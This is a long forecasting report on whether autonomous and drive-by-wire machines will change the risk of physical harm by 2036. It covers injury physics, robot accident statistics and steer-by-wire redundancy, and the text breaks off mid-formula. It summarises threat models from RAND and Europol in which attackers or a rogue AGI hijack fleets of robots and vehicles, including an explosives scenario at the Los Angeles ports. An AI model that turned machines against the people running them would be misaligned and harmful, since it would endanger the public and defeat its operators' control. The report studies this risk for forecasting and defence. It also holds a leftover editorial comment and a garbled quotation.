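# Will autonomous and drive-by-wire machines change the risk of physical harm by 2036?

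## What is being forecast, and why it is feared

An autonomous machine moves and does its work without a person steering it from moment to moment. Driverless taxis, warehouse carriers, some drones and some mining trucks already work this way. Ordinary cars are separately becoming drive-by-wire, which means that electrical signals carry the steering, braking and acceleration commands, and no shaft or hydraulic line runs from the driver to the wheels. Both changes let software move heavy objects, and many of the machines also have a data link to their maker.

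The forecast is that by 2036 autonomous and drive-by-wire machines will make up enough of the world's dangerous machinery to change the physical threat to people. An attacker could take control of them, a software fault could affect a whole fleet at about the same time, or an AI system could move them against the wishes of the people who run it. Automation also prevents injuries, mostly by replacing tired, drunk or distracted drivers, and a fair assessment has to subtract the injuries it prevents from those it causes.

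### Four shares and a product

Counting robots does not answer the question, because most robots cannot hurt anyone badly and most machines that can are not robots. It helps to start from N, the number of machines of every kind in use, and cut it down in four steps:

- d is the share of N that is dangerous, meaning that the machine has enough energy, force or payload to cause a life-threatening or disabling injury.
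- c is the share of the dangerous machines whose motion software can command.
- o is the share of those software-controlled machines that no person is able to override.
- r is the share of what then remains that has remote access, a data connection through which someone far away can change the software or send commands.

The number of exposed machines is then

N × d × c × o × r

Each share applies only to the machines that passed the previous step, so c is P(software control | dangerous), o is P(no override | dangerous and software-controlled), and so on. Defined this way, the shares multiply to an exact result. Multiplying four shares of the whole stock would be right only if the four properties were independent, and they are far from independent.

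Suppose a fleet of 100 machines consists of 10 robotaxis and 90 old tractors. All 100 can kill. The robotaxis also have the other three properties, while the tractors, with their levers and hydraulics, have none of them. The conditional shares are d = 1, c = 0.1, o = 1 and r = 1, and multiplying them by 100 gives the correct count of 10 machines. If each share were taken over the whole fleet instead, c, o and r would all be 0.1, and the result would be 0.1 machines, which is 100 times too low.

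Multiplying the shares can also overstate the number of exposed machines. Suppose the group gains 900 robot vacuum cleaners, which meet every condition except danger. One engineer gained control of 6,700 such vacuums in February 2026, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. If we add the 900, 91% of all machines are under software control, 91% have nobody to override them, 91% are online and 10% are dangerous. Simply multiplying these shares gives about 75 exposed machines, although the true number is still 10.

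The last share belongs in the product only when the harm requires remote access, as with a distant attacker or a bad over-the-air update. A fault built in at the factory doesn't require it, so for that case the product should stop at o.

### Levels, wires, stocks and flows

The usual measure of autonomy for road vehicles is a six-level scale from SAE International (2021), in *SAE revises levels of driving automation*. SAE International is an engineering standards body, and it published the current version of the scale jointly with the International Organization for Standardization.

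| SAE level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises the whole time |
| 3 | Drives, under set conditions | Takes over when the vehicle asks |
| 4 | Drives, within a permitted area or set of conditions | Need not take over there |
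| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Need not take over |

The step that matters for o is from level 3 to level 4. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* explains that at level 3 the user must be ready to take over, perhaps with a few seconds' notice. From level 4 upwards, the vehicle doesn't need anyone ready to take over. The same SAE revision separated remote assistance, in which a distant employee advises a stuck vehicle, from remote driving, in which the employee brakes and steers. A robotaxi with remote assistance is still operator-free because nobody continuously directs its motion.

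The levels are a poor guide to the other shares. They describe who is driving, whereas c depends on what software can do. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), vehicles at any level may carry crash-avoidance features that intervene, so a car at a low level can have software that brakes hard. The levels also don't show whether a car is drive-by-wire, since a level 0 car can be by-wire and a level 4 taxi can keep its steering column.

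Remote control, automation and autonomy differ in how a machine deals with something unexpected. Suppose a drone is carrying a parcel across a town and a crane stands where the map shows open air. Under remote control, a pilot on the ground sees the crane on a screen and steers around it. An automatic drone flies a route that its operator set before take-off, so the pilot has to step in. An autonomous drone finds its own way round. *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?*, from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, defines the last two cases this way and reserves the word "autonomous" for drones that handle unforeseen emergencies without a pilot. EASA bars autonomous drones from its "open" category, which has the lightest rules, but allows automatic drones in all categories.

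Other aviation bodies define autonomy differently. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which *Autonomous Operations Basics* cites, defines an unmanned aircraft as autonomous if it does not allow a pilot to intervene. A parcel drone that needs no pilot but has a supervisor who can press a button to make it land is therefore autonomous under the first definition but not under ICAO's.

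The button sends its signal to the drone's own software, so it works when the drone is off course but may do nothing when the software itself has gone wrong. A driver in a fully by-wire car is in a similar position, because even an alert driver can act only through the electronics. The forecast therefore needs two values of o: a narrow one that counts only operator-free machines, and a wide one that also includes machines whose human controls run through the same electronics that might fail or not carry out commands.

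The last distinction is between stock, the machines in use at a given date, and flow, the machines sold or installed in a year. Next year's stock is this year's plus sales minus scrappage. Forecasts usually give flows because sales figures are easy to get, but the risk to people depends on the stock. If cars lasted exactly twenty years and sales held steady, each year's sales would replace a twentieth of the fleet. A feature found in 10% of new cars would then spread to another 0.5% of the fleet each year, reaching 5% after ten years.

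### The fear, as its proponents state it

In 2018, before the present robot boom, a group from the University of Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions warned in a report on the malicious use of AI that if one system controls many robots, or many robots run identical systems, a single attack could cause simultaneous failures "on an otherwise implausible scale" (quoted in the World Economic Forum's *3 ways AI could threaten our world*). The roboticist Peter Stone took the warning seriously but denied that the danger was unique to driverless vehicles, since turning every traffic signal in a city green at once would also cause disaster. His objection is a good one, so the forecast has to consider how much risk the new machines add to a world that already contains centralised, hackable infrastructure.

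The fullest recent statement of this fear comes from the American research organisation RAND. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) says that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It argues that robots are computers with limbs, and that attackers break into computers. Many robots share the same vulnerability, so one successful method works on all the robots that share it. The new element is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a human can. An attacker with AGI, or a rogue AGI acting for itself, could find such flaws more easily and send out instructions that each robot would carry out intelligently in its own surroundings. The paper calls this a "robotics insider threat" because the hostile agent is already in the house, the depot or the refinery.

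How much harm an attack could do depends on who carries it out. For lone criminals, the paper lists stalking, extortion and assault, with a mass-casualty event as the worst case. Organised groups could carry out several such events, and states could wage something close to war. In the paper's most detailed scenario, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the highways and autonomous locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area.

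Besides a software update, that scenario requires someone to obtain the explosives and load them, and most of the danger comes from the tanks. It also requires AGI, and Vermeer and colleagues concede that experts disagree about when that might arrive. They give no probability for any of it. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they think existing security practice for physical systems could reduce those risks if people applied it. They are most concerned about machines that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run an AGI model, few of which exist yet.

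The remedies they list fit the four shares fairly well. Caps on speed and torque lower d. A secure channel for human controllers lowers o, at least while the software carries out commands sent over it. Banning wireless reception from unauthorised sources lowers r, as does requiring robots to take updates only by cable at approved charging stations.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, examines the subject from the perspective of crime in *The Unmanned Future(s)*, which its Innovation Lab published on 8 December 2025. *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarises the Innovation Lab's claim that 2022 was a turning point, when organised crime began to use unmanned systems in the air, on the ground and under water. *The Unmanned Future(s)* also describes a scenario for 2035 in which robots have moved out of fenced industrial sites into streets,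 hospitals and homes, and many depend on constant connections and cloud software. Van der Hoeven, in *Europol Warns*, identifies this dependence as the weakness that would let attackers manipulate the robots remotely.

*Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035* (Hart, 2025) describes scenarios in which hijacked care robots spy on families or groom children, hacked vehicles serve as weapons, and terrorists attack cities with swarms of drones salvaged from war zones.

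Europol offers this as foresight and disclaims prediction. It also stresses how limited today's machines are: heise online's *Drones and robots in crime fighting* lists restricted autonomy among the reasons the agency gives for the police's own difficulty in using them. Its firmest points concern the present. European drone rules "primary[ily]" address remotely piloted systems

 and leave "a void" for autonomous operation, according to the passages in Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats*, and the police can stop only a limited number of rogue drones.

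Giovanni Luca Masala, a roboticist at the University of Kent, told Hart that adoption depends on the market, cost and the ability to mass-produce robots, any of which could hold back the spread that Europol imagines. He agreed with Europol's recommendations. Martim Brandão, a roboticist at King's College London, told Hart it was plausible that home robots would be hacked for spying and blackmail, because they are numerous and online. He knew of no evidence for the more violent predictions, and he worried more about police and intelligence agencies exploiting the same security flaws.

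Much of what Europol describes as already happening is misuse by owners rather than hijacking. For example, a smuggler buys a drone and flies it over a prison wall. Such misuse grows with the supply of cheap, capable machines and depends little on o or r.

### Why a raw total misleads

Vermeer and colleagues illustrate their case with a chart in which robots far outnumber the American federal workforce, civilian and military. They calculated the robot total by adding figures for the autonomous mobile robot market, autonomous vehicle sales and drone sales.

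These are worldwide flows, while the workforce is a stock in one country. The sources behind the chart include a forecast of 2.8 million mobile-robot shipments by 2030, a Goldman Sachs forecast that partially autonomous cars will make up 10% of new sales by then, and a market page on drones as consumer electronics. A partially autonomous car generally has a driver who can override it, and a consumer drone usually has a pilot and weighs little. The chart was meant to give a sense of how many devices an AI agent might one day inhabit, and it does, but it applies none of the four shares.

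A broader definition of "robot" makes the totals larger but less informative. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts current output at about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots a year. Extending the trends to 2031, which Epoch AI itself calls naive, gives about 75 million humanoids, 24 million four-legged robots, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. Wheeled robots, which are now mostly vacuum cleaners, make up nearly three fifths of that total of about a billion.

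### How much harm there is already

Road traffic is the largest source of harm in the baseline. Crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). The 21% is the fall in the death rate since 2011. The number of deaths fell by 9%, according to Global NCAP's *WHO reports road safety progress as global leaders adopt new Declaration*, even though the world added more than a billion motor vehicles over the same years. Even a correct count of machines is therefore a weak predictor of harm.

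The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives a homicide rate of 5.1 per 100,000 people for 2024, or roughly 415,000 victims in a world of about 8.15 billion. That fits the range of 400,000 to 450,000 a year that UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, reports for the past two decades, with a spike to 458,000 in 2021. The Statistics Division also records 37,163 documented civilian deaths in armed conflict in 2025, down from 48,011 the year before. The 2025 count excludes soldiers and another 13,165 victims of unknown status.

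Together these come to about 1.6 million deaths a year. Serious injuries are far more common, but countries count them less reliably, so this report has to use deaths as its measure of harm.

How large a change must be to matter is a judgement, and the threshold should be different for an average year than for a terrible day. For an average year, 5% of the baseline seems reasonable, or about 80,000 deaths more or fewer. That is more than homicides usually fluctuate, and somewhat less than the fall in annual road deaths between 2011 and 2025, which was roughly 115,000. A 7% cut in road deaths would be enough to reach the threshold.

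An attack could fall far short of that and still change the threat. The roads kill about 3,200 people on an ordinary day. A hijacked fleet that killed as many in an afternoon would add less than 0.3% to the year's total, but no government would dismiss it. Events of this kind should be judged by their likelihood. The threshold could be, for example, a yearly chance of at least 1% that one command or one fault kills a thousand people or more, which adds up to nearly one chance in ten over ten years. The two tests are independent, since automation could save 80,000 lives a year on the roads and also make such an event possible.

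<!-- Two slips to correct in the Europol passage: delete the empty marker after "manipulate them from afar."; and replace the garbled quoted word before "address remotely piloted systems" with: primarily (no quotation marks). -->

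## Which machines can seriously injure a person

The first of the four shares, d, depends on where we draw the line between machines that can only bruise someone and machines that can kill or disable them. Weight and speed clearly put a truck in the second group, but they don't settle the question for a factory arm that moves more slowly than a person walks, or for a drone that could carry a grenade despite weighing no more than a bag of sugar.

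### How a moving machine injures

Impact is the injury mechanism most familiar from the roads. When a car hits a pedestrian, it accelerates their body to roughly the car's speed within a fraction of a second.

Even a very slow machine can crush a person by pressing them against something that won't give way, such as a wall or the ground, and continuing to push. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes a 1984 case in which an operator with 15 years' die-casting experience died between the back of a hydraulic robot and a steel safety bar. A vehicle can also crush a person by driving over them. *Factors Influencing Fatalities or Severe Injuries to Pedestrians Lying on the Road* reports that over seven years in Japan, vehicles hit 2,452 people who were lying on the road, and 797 of them (about a third) died, compared with under 3% of all pedestrian victims in the same police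 database. Most of these collisions happened at night and in rural areas, so crushing probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

A light machine with a bare propeller or a mower blade can do lasting damage, because cutting depends on the edge and how fast it moves. A drone that loses power over a street can injure someone because gravity supplies the energy as it falls. A machine carrying a payload such as an explosive or a corrosive liquid only has to get close to a person to injure them.

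### Energy, and where it misleads

The energy of a moving object is

E = ½mv²

where m is the mass in kilograms, v the speed in metres per second and E the energy in joules. Doubling the mass doubles the energy, but doubling the speed quadruples it. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second, so an 1,800 kg car has ½ × 1,800 × 13.9², or about 174,000 joules.

| Machine | Mass | Speed | Energy |
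|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,800 kg | 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) | 174,000 J |
| Small drone | 1 kg | 15 m/s | 113 J |
| Humanoid robot, walking | 60 kg | 1.5 m/s | 68 J |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 4 kg | 0.3 m/s | 0.2 J |

The car has about 1,500 times the energy of the drone and nearly a million times that of the vacuum. The formula works well for machines with very high or very low energy, but it is less reliable for those in between.

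Even for the car, the figure overstates the energy that reaches the victim. A 75 kg pedestrian who ends up moving at the car's speed has gained about 7,000 joules, or 4% of the car's original energy. A truck ten times as heavy would transfer hardly any more at the same speed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, explains in *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) that weight plays little part in pedestrian injuries because even a small car vastly outweighs a person.

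For an industrial arm, the formula instead underestimates the danger, because it counts only the energy the arm already has, and the motors keep adding more. If the moving parts weigh 100 kg and travel at 0.25 m/s, their energy is about 3 joules, roughly that of a litre of water after falling 30 centimetres. But if the motors push with 2,000 newtons, about the weight of 200 kg, they can hold that force on someone's chest until somebody cuts the power. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes the first American robot death, at a car plant in 1979. An arm that fetched parts struck a worker and kept working, and nobody found the victim for another 30 minutes.

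A humanoid's walking energy is also a poor guide to how badly it can injure someone. If a 60 kg humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, gravity adds about 470 joules, seven times the energy it had while walking, and it could land on a small child. The robot can also pick up a kitchen knife, which can kill with very little energy.

### What speed does to a pedestrian

For cars, researchers can compare impact speed with what happened to the victim across many real crashes. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (2019) pooled 20 studies of this kind and found that each extra km/h raises the odds of death by 11%. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) analysed 202 crashes from 2015 to 2022 involving pedestrians aged 16 or over. Investigators had estimated the speeds from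 evidence at the scene, crash reconstructions and, in some cases, the cars' data recorders. Severe crashes are over-represented in the databases they used, so Monfort and Mueller weighted the cases to match the national mix of injuries before fitting their curves.

| Chance that the pedestrian dies | Pooled studies (2019) | Monfort and Mueller |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 50% | 59 km/h | 68 km/h |
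| 75% | 69 km/h | 77 km/h |
| 90% | 80 km/h | 86 km/h |

The two curves differ most at low speeds. The weighting probably accounts for some of the difference, because a sample with too many severe crashes makes every speed look deadlier. The pooled analysis also found signs of publication bias in its sources. But 202 crashes is a small sample. At 50 km/h, the car in the energy table would kill about one in ten of the pedestrians it hit on the newer curve, and somewhat more than one in four on the older one.

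Serious injuries can occur at much lower speeds. Monfort and Mueller estimate that an impact at 24 km/h has a 10% chance of causing serious or fatal injury, and that an impact at 49 km/h has a 50% chance. Road-safety researchers commonly treat a 10% risk as the limit of a "safe" impact.

A vehicle's shape also affects how badly it injures a pedestrian. The front edge of the median pickup's bonnet was 33 cm higher than the median car's. At 56 km/h, a pedestrian had a 52% chance of serious injury when hit by the median car and a 91% chance when hit by the median pickup. A tall front throws the pedestrian forward, where the vehicle may run them over. A low front could therefore make driverless shuttles less dangerous, regardless of their software.

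### Limits for drones and for robots beside people

The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the injury that drones may cause if they routinely fly over people. Its *OOP Executive Summary* (2021) sets out four categories. A Category 1 drone must weigh less than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) with everything on board. A Category 2 drone must not injure a person as badly as a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy (about 15 joules) would. Neither may have exposed rotating parts that could cut skin. Category 3 raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules) and restricts where and how the drone flies, according to the law firm Rupprecht Law. Category 4 allows heavier drones that have a type certificate, which reduces the likelihood of a crash rather than its force.

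A rigid 1 kg object reaches the Category 2 limit after falling 1.5 metres. The 1 kg drone in the energy table has more than seven times that energy and over three times the Category 3 limit. It could still qualify for either category, because the rule compares injuries, and a drone that bends or breaks on impact transfers less energy than a rigid object. The pilots' association AOPA says the FAA based the categories partly on research published in 2017. The limits are maximums for permitted flights and, unlike the pedestrian curves, don't give the chance of a serious injury.

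Larger drones are clearly dangerous. The FAA has proposed rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). They would allow drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) for package delivery and up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg) for farming. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final version has been under review since July 2026 and is due by 7 December. A 25 kg drone flying at 15 m/s has about 2,800 joules of kinetic energy. A 600 kg drone that falls ten metres lands with about 59,000 joules, as much as the 1,800 kg car has at 29 km/h.

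The main international standard for factory robots is ISO 10218. According to The Robot Report, its 2025 revision added the requirements for robots that work beside people, which had been in a separate document. These robots usually have no fence, so the standard limits what happens when they touch someone. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, describes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part in place, such as a hand against a table. In transient contact, it pushes a body part that is free to move.

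The standard limits both force and pressure, because the same push can be harmless or damaging depending on the area it acts on. If an arm pushes with 100 newtons, the pressure is 10 newtons per square centimetre when the force is spread over 10 square centimetres of padding. The pressure is 1,000 newtons per square centimetre when the same force acts through the edge of a metal part with a contact area of 0.1 square centimetres. The force limits therefore matter mostly for broad contact, and the pressure limits for sharp edges on tools and workpieces.

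These limits are meant to prevent any injury, so an arm that stays within them is far from crushing anyone. But many collaborative arms stay within the limits because their controllers cap speed and force, and a fault or an attacker may remove those caps. An arm whose motors are too weak to crush anyone is safer than a strong arm whose controller limits its force. The revised standard adds cybersecurity requirements where security affects safety, and sorts robots into two classes by mass, force and speed, according to the component maker IDEC. The standard does not cover drones, police robots or military robots (ISO, 2025).

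### What industrial robots have done so far

Robots have killed few people at work. Layne searched the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", read each case, and confirmed 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, or fewer than two a year. He thinks the search missed some deaths, because the census had no separate code for robots and some descriptions were brief.

Crushing was the main danger, with 25 of the 41 victims caught in machinery or compressed by it. In 32 cases, a robot made contact while moving under its own power. Thirty-four of the deaths involved robots fixed in place. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. Where the records describe the work, the victim had usually gone in to clear a jam, clean a sensor or find a fault.

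The pattern shows that a fence protects people while they stay outside it, but somebody has to go in when the robot jams. Layne recommends keeping the guards, and shutting off the power and locking the switch before anyone enters so that nobody can turn it back on. That would also stop a hijacked robot, since software cannot move motors that have no power. Only 10 of the 41 records mention a cell, cage or safety curtain, but the descriptions are too incomplete to show how many victims were inside one.

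Non-fatal injuries are more common and mostly minor. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,076 claims in a system that insures about two thirds of the state's workers. About 85% involved medical care alone or no more than a week off work, and about 7% ended in death or permanent (mostly partial) disability. A fifth were for strains and similar injuries, some of them from lifting robot parts, so not all the claims involved a moving robot. Workers were near an uncaged robot in 31% of claims and a caged one in 14%, but the records are unclear for the other 55%, so these figures can't show how well cages work.

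More serious accidents appear in the reports that American employers must file when a worker is hospitalized, has an amputation or loses an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54, mainly amputating fingers or fracturing heads and torsos. Mobile robots caused 23, mainly breaking legs and feet. NASP, an association of safety professionals, says the federal system received 70,206 severe injury reports of all kinds from 2015 to 2021, so robots account for roughly one in a thousand. OSHA's *Severe Injury Report* estimates that the system covers about half of American workers. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports that 369 accidents injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

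The number of accidents hasn't risen with the number of robots. Robot-related deaths in the United States stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while yearly robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards helped. This is plausible, but claims alone can't separate the effect of standards from the effect of changes in Ohio's factories.

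This record is less useful for judging the risk from mobile robots or deliberate attacks. Most of the robots in it were bolted to the floor, and many of the victims had approached them to fix something. An attacker who took over a fenced arm could hurt only people within its reach, and on most shifts nobody would be that close. Mobile robots can go to where people are. They caused 7 of the 41 deaths in Layne's data and 23 of the 77 severe accidents in the later data, but the two sources count different things, so the difference doesn't prove a trend.

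### Sorting the machines

A machine is dangerous as built if its hardware could give a person it hits, traps or falls on about a 10% chance of serious injury. Road-safety researchers use this threshold, and it is a reasonable one here. This definition excludes software limits on speed or force, because a fault or an attack could remove them. Only cars have injury curves to check against, so the classifications of other machines are judgements.

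Small camera drones are the hardest machines to classify, and their classification matters because there are so many of them. In theory, their impact energy exceeds the FAA's limits, and a blow to the head could be serious. But most strikes would transfer only part of that energy, so this report groups them with the machines that need a payload to be dangerous. A full-size humanoid counts as dangerous as built, even with empty hands, because of the weight that could fall on someone. A robot lawnmower only just qualifies, since its blades could cut off a finger or toe but are unlikely to kill.

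| Machine | Sorting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, vans, buses and trucks | Dangerous as built | Can far exceed 24 km/h, and can crush at any speed |
| Tractors, mining trucks and building machines | Dangerous as built | Heavy enough to crush at walking pace |
| Fixed industrial arms | Dangerous as built | Motors can pin or strike a person with great force |
| Automated forklifts and heavy warehouse carriers | Dangerous as built | Can trap a person against a wall or rack |
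| Full-size humanoids | Dangerous as built | About 470 J in a fall, and can also hold a tool |
| Large delivery and farm drones | Dangerous as built | Thousands of joules in flight or in a fall |
| Attack drones with a built-in warhead | Dangerous as built | The explosive is part of the machine |
| Robot lawnmowers | Dangerous as built, narrowly | Blades can amputate fingers or toes |
| Small camera drones, from 250 g to a few kilograms | Only with a payload | Most strikes injure lightly, but the drone can carry an explosive |
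| Small collaborative arms with weak motors | Only with a tool | The bare arm cannot crush, but a blade or hot tool can maim |
| Four-legged robots and small humanoids | Only with a tool or payload | Too light to do much harm in a fall, but able to carry a weapon |
| Pavement delivery robots | Only with a payload | Slow and fairly light, but with room for a bomb |
| Drones under 250 g with guarded propellers | Not dangerous | Little mass, no exposed blades and almost no carrying capacity |
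| Robot vacuum cleaners | Not dangerous | About 0.2 J, with weak motors |

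## What software can move in a car, and what drive-by-wire changes

Every car is dangerous as built, so the next share to estimate is c, the share of cars whose motion software can command. In a typical recent car, software can already steer, accelerate and brake, even though the driver's controls still work through a steering column and brake fluid. Counting only drive-by-wire cars would therefore make c far too small.

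### From pedal to tyre in three cars

In an old car without electronics, the steering wheel turns a steel column, and a gear at the bottom of the column pushes a bar (the rack) sideways to turn the front wheels. The brake pedal pushes a piston, which drives fluid through pipes and presses pads against the discs at the wheels. The accelerator pedal pulls a cable that lets more air into the engine. A pump or a vacuum chamber may add force, but only in response to the driver, so software cannot steer, brake or accelerate the car.

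A typical recent car keeps the steering column and brake fluid, and adds motors and valves that a computer operates. Its accelerator is already fully by wire. Sensors measure the pedal's position, and a computer sets the engine's air valve or the current to an electric motor. In the steering, a sensor measures how hard the driver is turning, and an electric motor adds force in the same direction. Automotive IQ's *What Is Steer-by-Wire?* (2026) explains that the column stays in place as a backup. The motor can also turn the front wheels when nobody is holding the steering wheel, as it does in automatic parking.

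Such a car has a pump and a set of valves between the brake pedal and the wheels. Stability control uses them to brake a single wheel and pull the car out of a skid, and automatic emergency braking uses them to stop the car. The valves can also hold pressure back, which lets anti-lock brakes release a wheel that is about to lock while the driver is still pressing the pedal.

In a full drive-by-wire car, sensors detect the driver's movements, and no mechanical link carries them to the wheels or brakes. One motor turns the steering rack, and another at the steering wheel imitates road resistance. The brakes are electromechanical, with a motor at each wheel that squeezes the pads against the disc. Cheng's *Li Auto uses the Li L9 Livis to make its case* describes the first such braking system from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, which has no brake fluid, pump or hydraulic lines.

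Software in NIO's ET9 also sets how far the front wheels turn when the driver turns the steering wheel. The steering ratio goes as low as 6:1, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), so a quarter turn of the steering wheel can turn the front wheels by 15 degrees. At a ratio of 15:1, the same quarter turn would turn them by 6 degrees. A column and rack fix the ratio mechanically, but in a by-wire car software can change it while the car is moving.

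| | Old mechanical car | Typical recent car | Full drive-by-wire car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering force | Driver's hands, sometimes with a pump | Driver's hands and an electric motor | Electric motor only |
| Acceleration | Cable | Electronic | Electronic |
| Braking force | Driver's foot, through fluid | Driver's foot and a pump, through fluid | Electric motor at each wheel |
| What software can command | Nothing | Steering, acceleration and braking | The same, plus the response to the driver's controls |
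| What the driver can do against it | Not needed | Push back through the column and the fluid | Send signals to the electronics |

Software control of a car's motion came years before drive-by-wire. UNECE's *Regulation No 79 of the Economic Commission for Europe* (2008), a United Nations steering rule whose text took effect in 2005, already defines systems that steer automatically to keep a lane or park. The rule then required automatic steering to switch off at little more than 10 km/h, but lane-keeping now works at motorway speeds. The first production car with steer-by-wire went on sale in 2013.

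Replacing a typical recent car with a by-wire one therefore does not change c. It changes only the wide version of o, the share that nobody can override.

### A false command and a loss of power

If software wrongly commands a sharp left turn on a motorway, the driver of a typical recent car can resist it, because the driver and the motor turn the same steering column and the car follows whichever applies more force. The UN rule requires that drivers be able to override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action, and engineers can meet it by limiting the force the assistance can apply.

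If the steering motor's torque is capped at 5 newton-metres, the driver can easily overpower it, because pulling with 300 newtons on the rim of a wheel with a 19 cm radius produces 57 newton-metres. But the motor has to be strong enough to turn the tyres of a parked car, so it may be capable of far more than the cap allows. The cap is often a software setting that can be removed, as it is on many collaborative robot arms. If the motor then produced 80 newton-metres, it would overpower the same driver. The steering column therefore gives drivers a chance of resisting a false command, but doesn't guarantee that they can.

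In a steer-by-wire car, the driver cannot physically resist a bad steering correction, because however hard they pull on the wheel, the force reaches only the motor that imitates the feel of the road. Carmakers want this separation because it improves some corrections by keeping the driver from interfering with them. For example, a car that brakes with its left wheels on ice and its right wheels on dry tarmac tends to swing to the right. Dominic Neumann of the supplier Bosch told Automotive IQ that a steer-by-wire car can counter-steer by itself and "remove the driver from the loop", which shortens the braking distance.

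In a steer-by-wire car with hydraulic brakes, the driver can usually still stop by pressing the brake pedal, which pushes fluid to the brakes, although software could interfere through the anti-lock valves. In a full drive-by-wire car, the pedal only sends an electronic signal. Pressing harder makes no difference if the fault affects the electronics that read the pedal or the software that acts on it.

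The designs differ more when power is lost. When electric assistance fails in a typical recent car, the steering becomes heavy but keeps working for as long as the car rolls. The UN rule limits how heavy it may become. At 10 km/h, a driver must be able to steer into a curve with a 12-metre radius using no more than 150 newtons of force when everything works, and into a gentler 20-metre curve using no more than 300 newtons after a failure. The higher limit is roughly the weight of 30 kg, which is unpleasant, but most drivers can manage it for a few seconds.

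A steer-by-wire car cannot be steered without power, so it needs a reserve supply. The 2005 text of the UN rule requires that, if the energy source for the steering signals fails, the car has enough stored energy to steer through at least 24 figures of eight at 10 km/h, with loops 40 metres across. That is about 6 km of continuous turning, or 36 minutes.

China's new steering standard, State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 17675-2025* (2025), includes the option of slowing the car if the power source shared by the steering motors and control electronics fails. The car must slow to 10 km/h or stop while it still has enough energy for 18 lane changes. In the test, it makes these lane changes within 90 seconds at about 20 km/h, covering 500 metres. If the brakes have also become too weak, the car must stop.

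The same standard protects the driver from a sudden stop in traffic. After the car detects a fault, it must wait at least 60 seconds before slowing down automatically, and may then brake only gently, unless another system such as emergency braking activates. A car at 120 km/h covers 2 km in those 60 seconds. All this depends on the condition of the reserve, so the car must warn the driver when its battery has aged too much for the car to complete the lane changes.

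### What takes the place of the steel

Engineers replace the mechanical link with redundant parts that take over when others fail. In April, the American supplier Nexteer (2026) began series production of a steering system with two controllers, two power supplies, several communication links and two ways of driving the rack. Nexteer says the backup takes over within milliseconds of a single fault. In *Li Auto unveils $80,000 L9 Livis SUV* (2026), GlobalChinaEV reports that Li Auto has also built redundancy across its steering, brakes and electric drive. Such a design can help because braking the left and right wheels unequally also turns a car.

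Duplicating everything is expensive, so suppliers are looking for parts that don't need a backup. According to Automotive IQ, no single fault in a steer-by-wire system may stop the car from steering or leave the driver with a steering wheel that has no resistance. Bosch now uses one processor and a simpler motor at the steering wheel. If that unit fails, the unit at the rack takes over, and the steering wheel switches to passive damping so that it doesn't spin freely. The design is smaller and cheaper than one with two processors at each end.

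Suppliers describe the result with a grade called ASIL (automotive safety integrity level), which the standard ISO 26262 defines from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and whether a driver could still control the car. Losing all steering at speed scores badly on all three, so it gets a D. For random hardware failures, the target for a D is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of operation. If a million cars each drove 300 hours a year, a system that just met the target would fail dangerously about three times a year across the fleet.

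Nobody can check such a target by driving. Liu Liguo, who heads vehicle electric R&D at Li Auto, told Cheng that the company's by-wire chassis had covered more than four million kilometres in road tests without ever failing completely, even when testers disconnected signals by hand. At an average of 50 km/h, four million kilometres takes 80,000 hours, which is less than a thousandth of 100 million hours. Confidence in the grade therefore rests mostly on analysis, in which engineers estimate how often each part fails and work out how often the main part and its backup would fail together.

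### Two channels, one bad command

That analysis depends on whether the channels fail independently. Let p be the chance that one channel fails during a trip, and β the share of those failures whose cause also disables the other channel. The chance of losing both is then approximately

p² + βp

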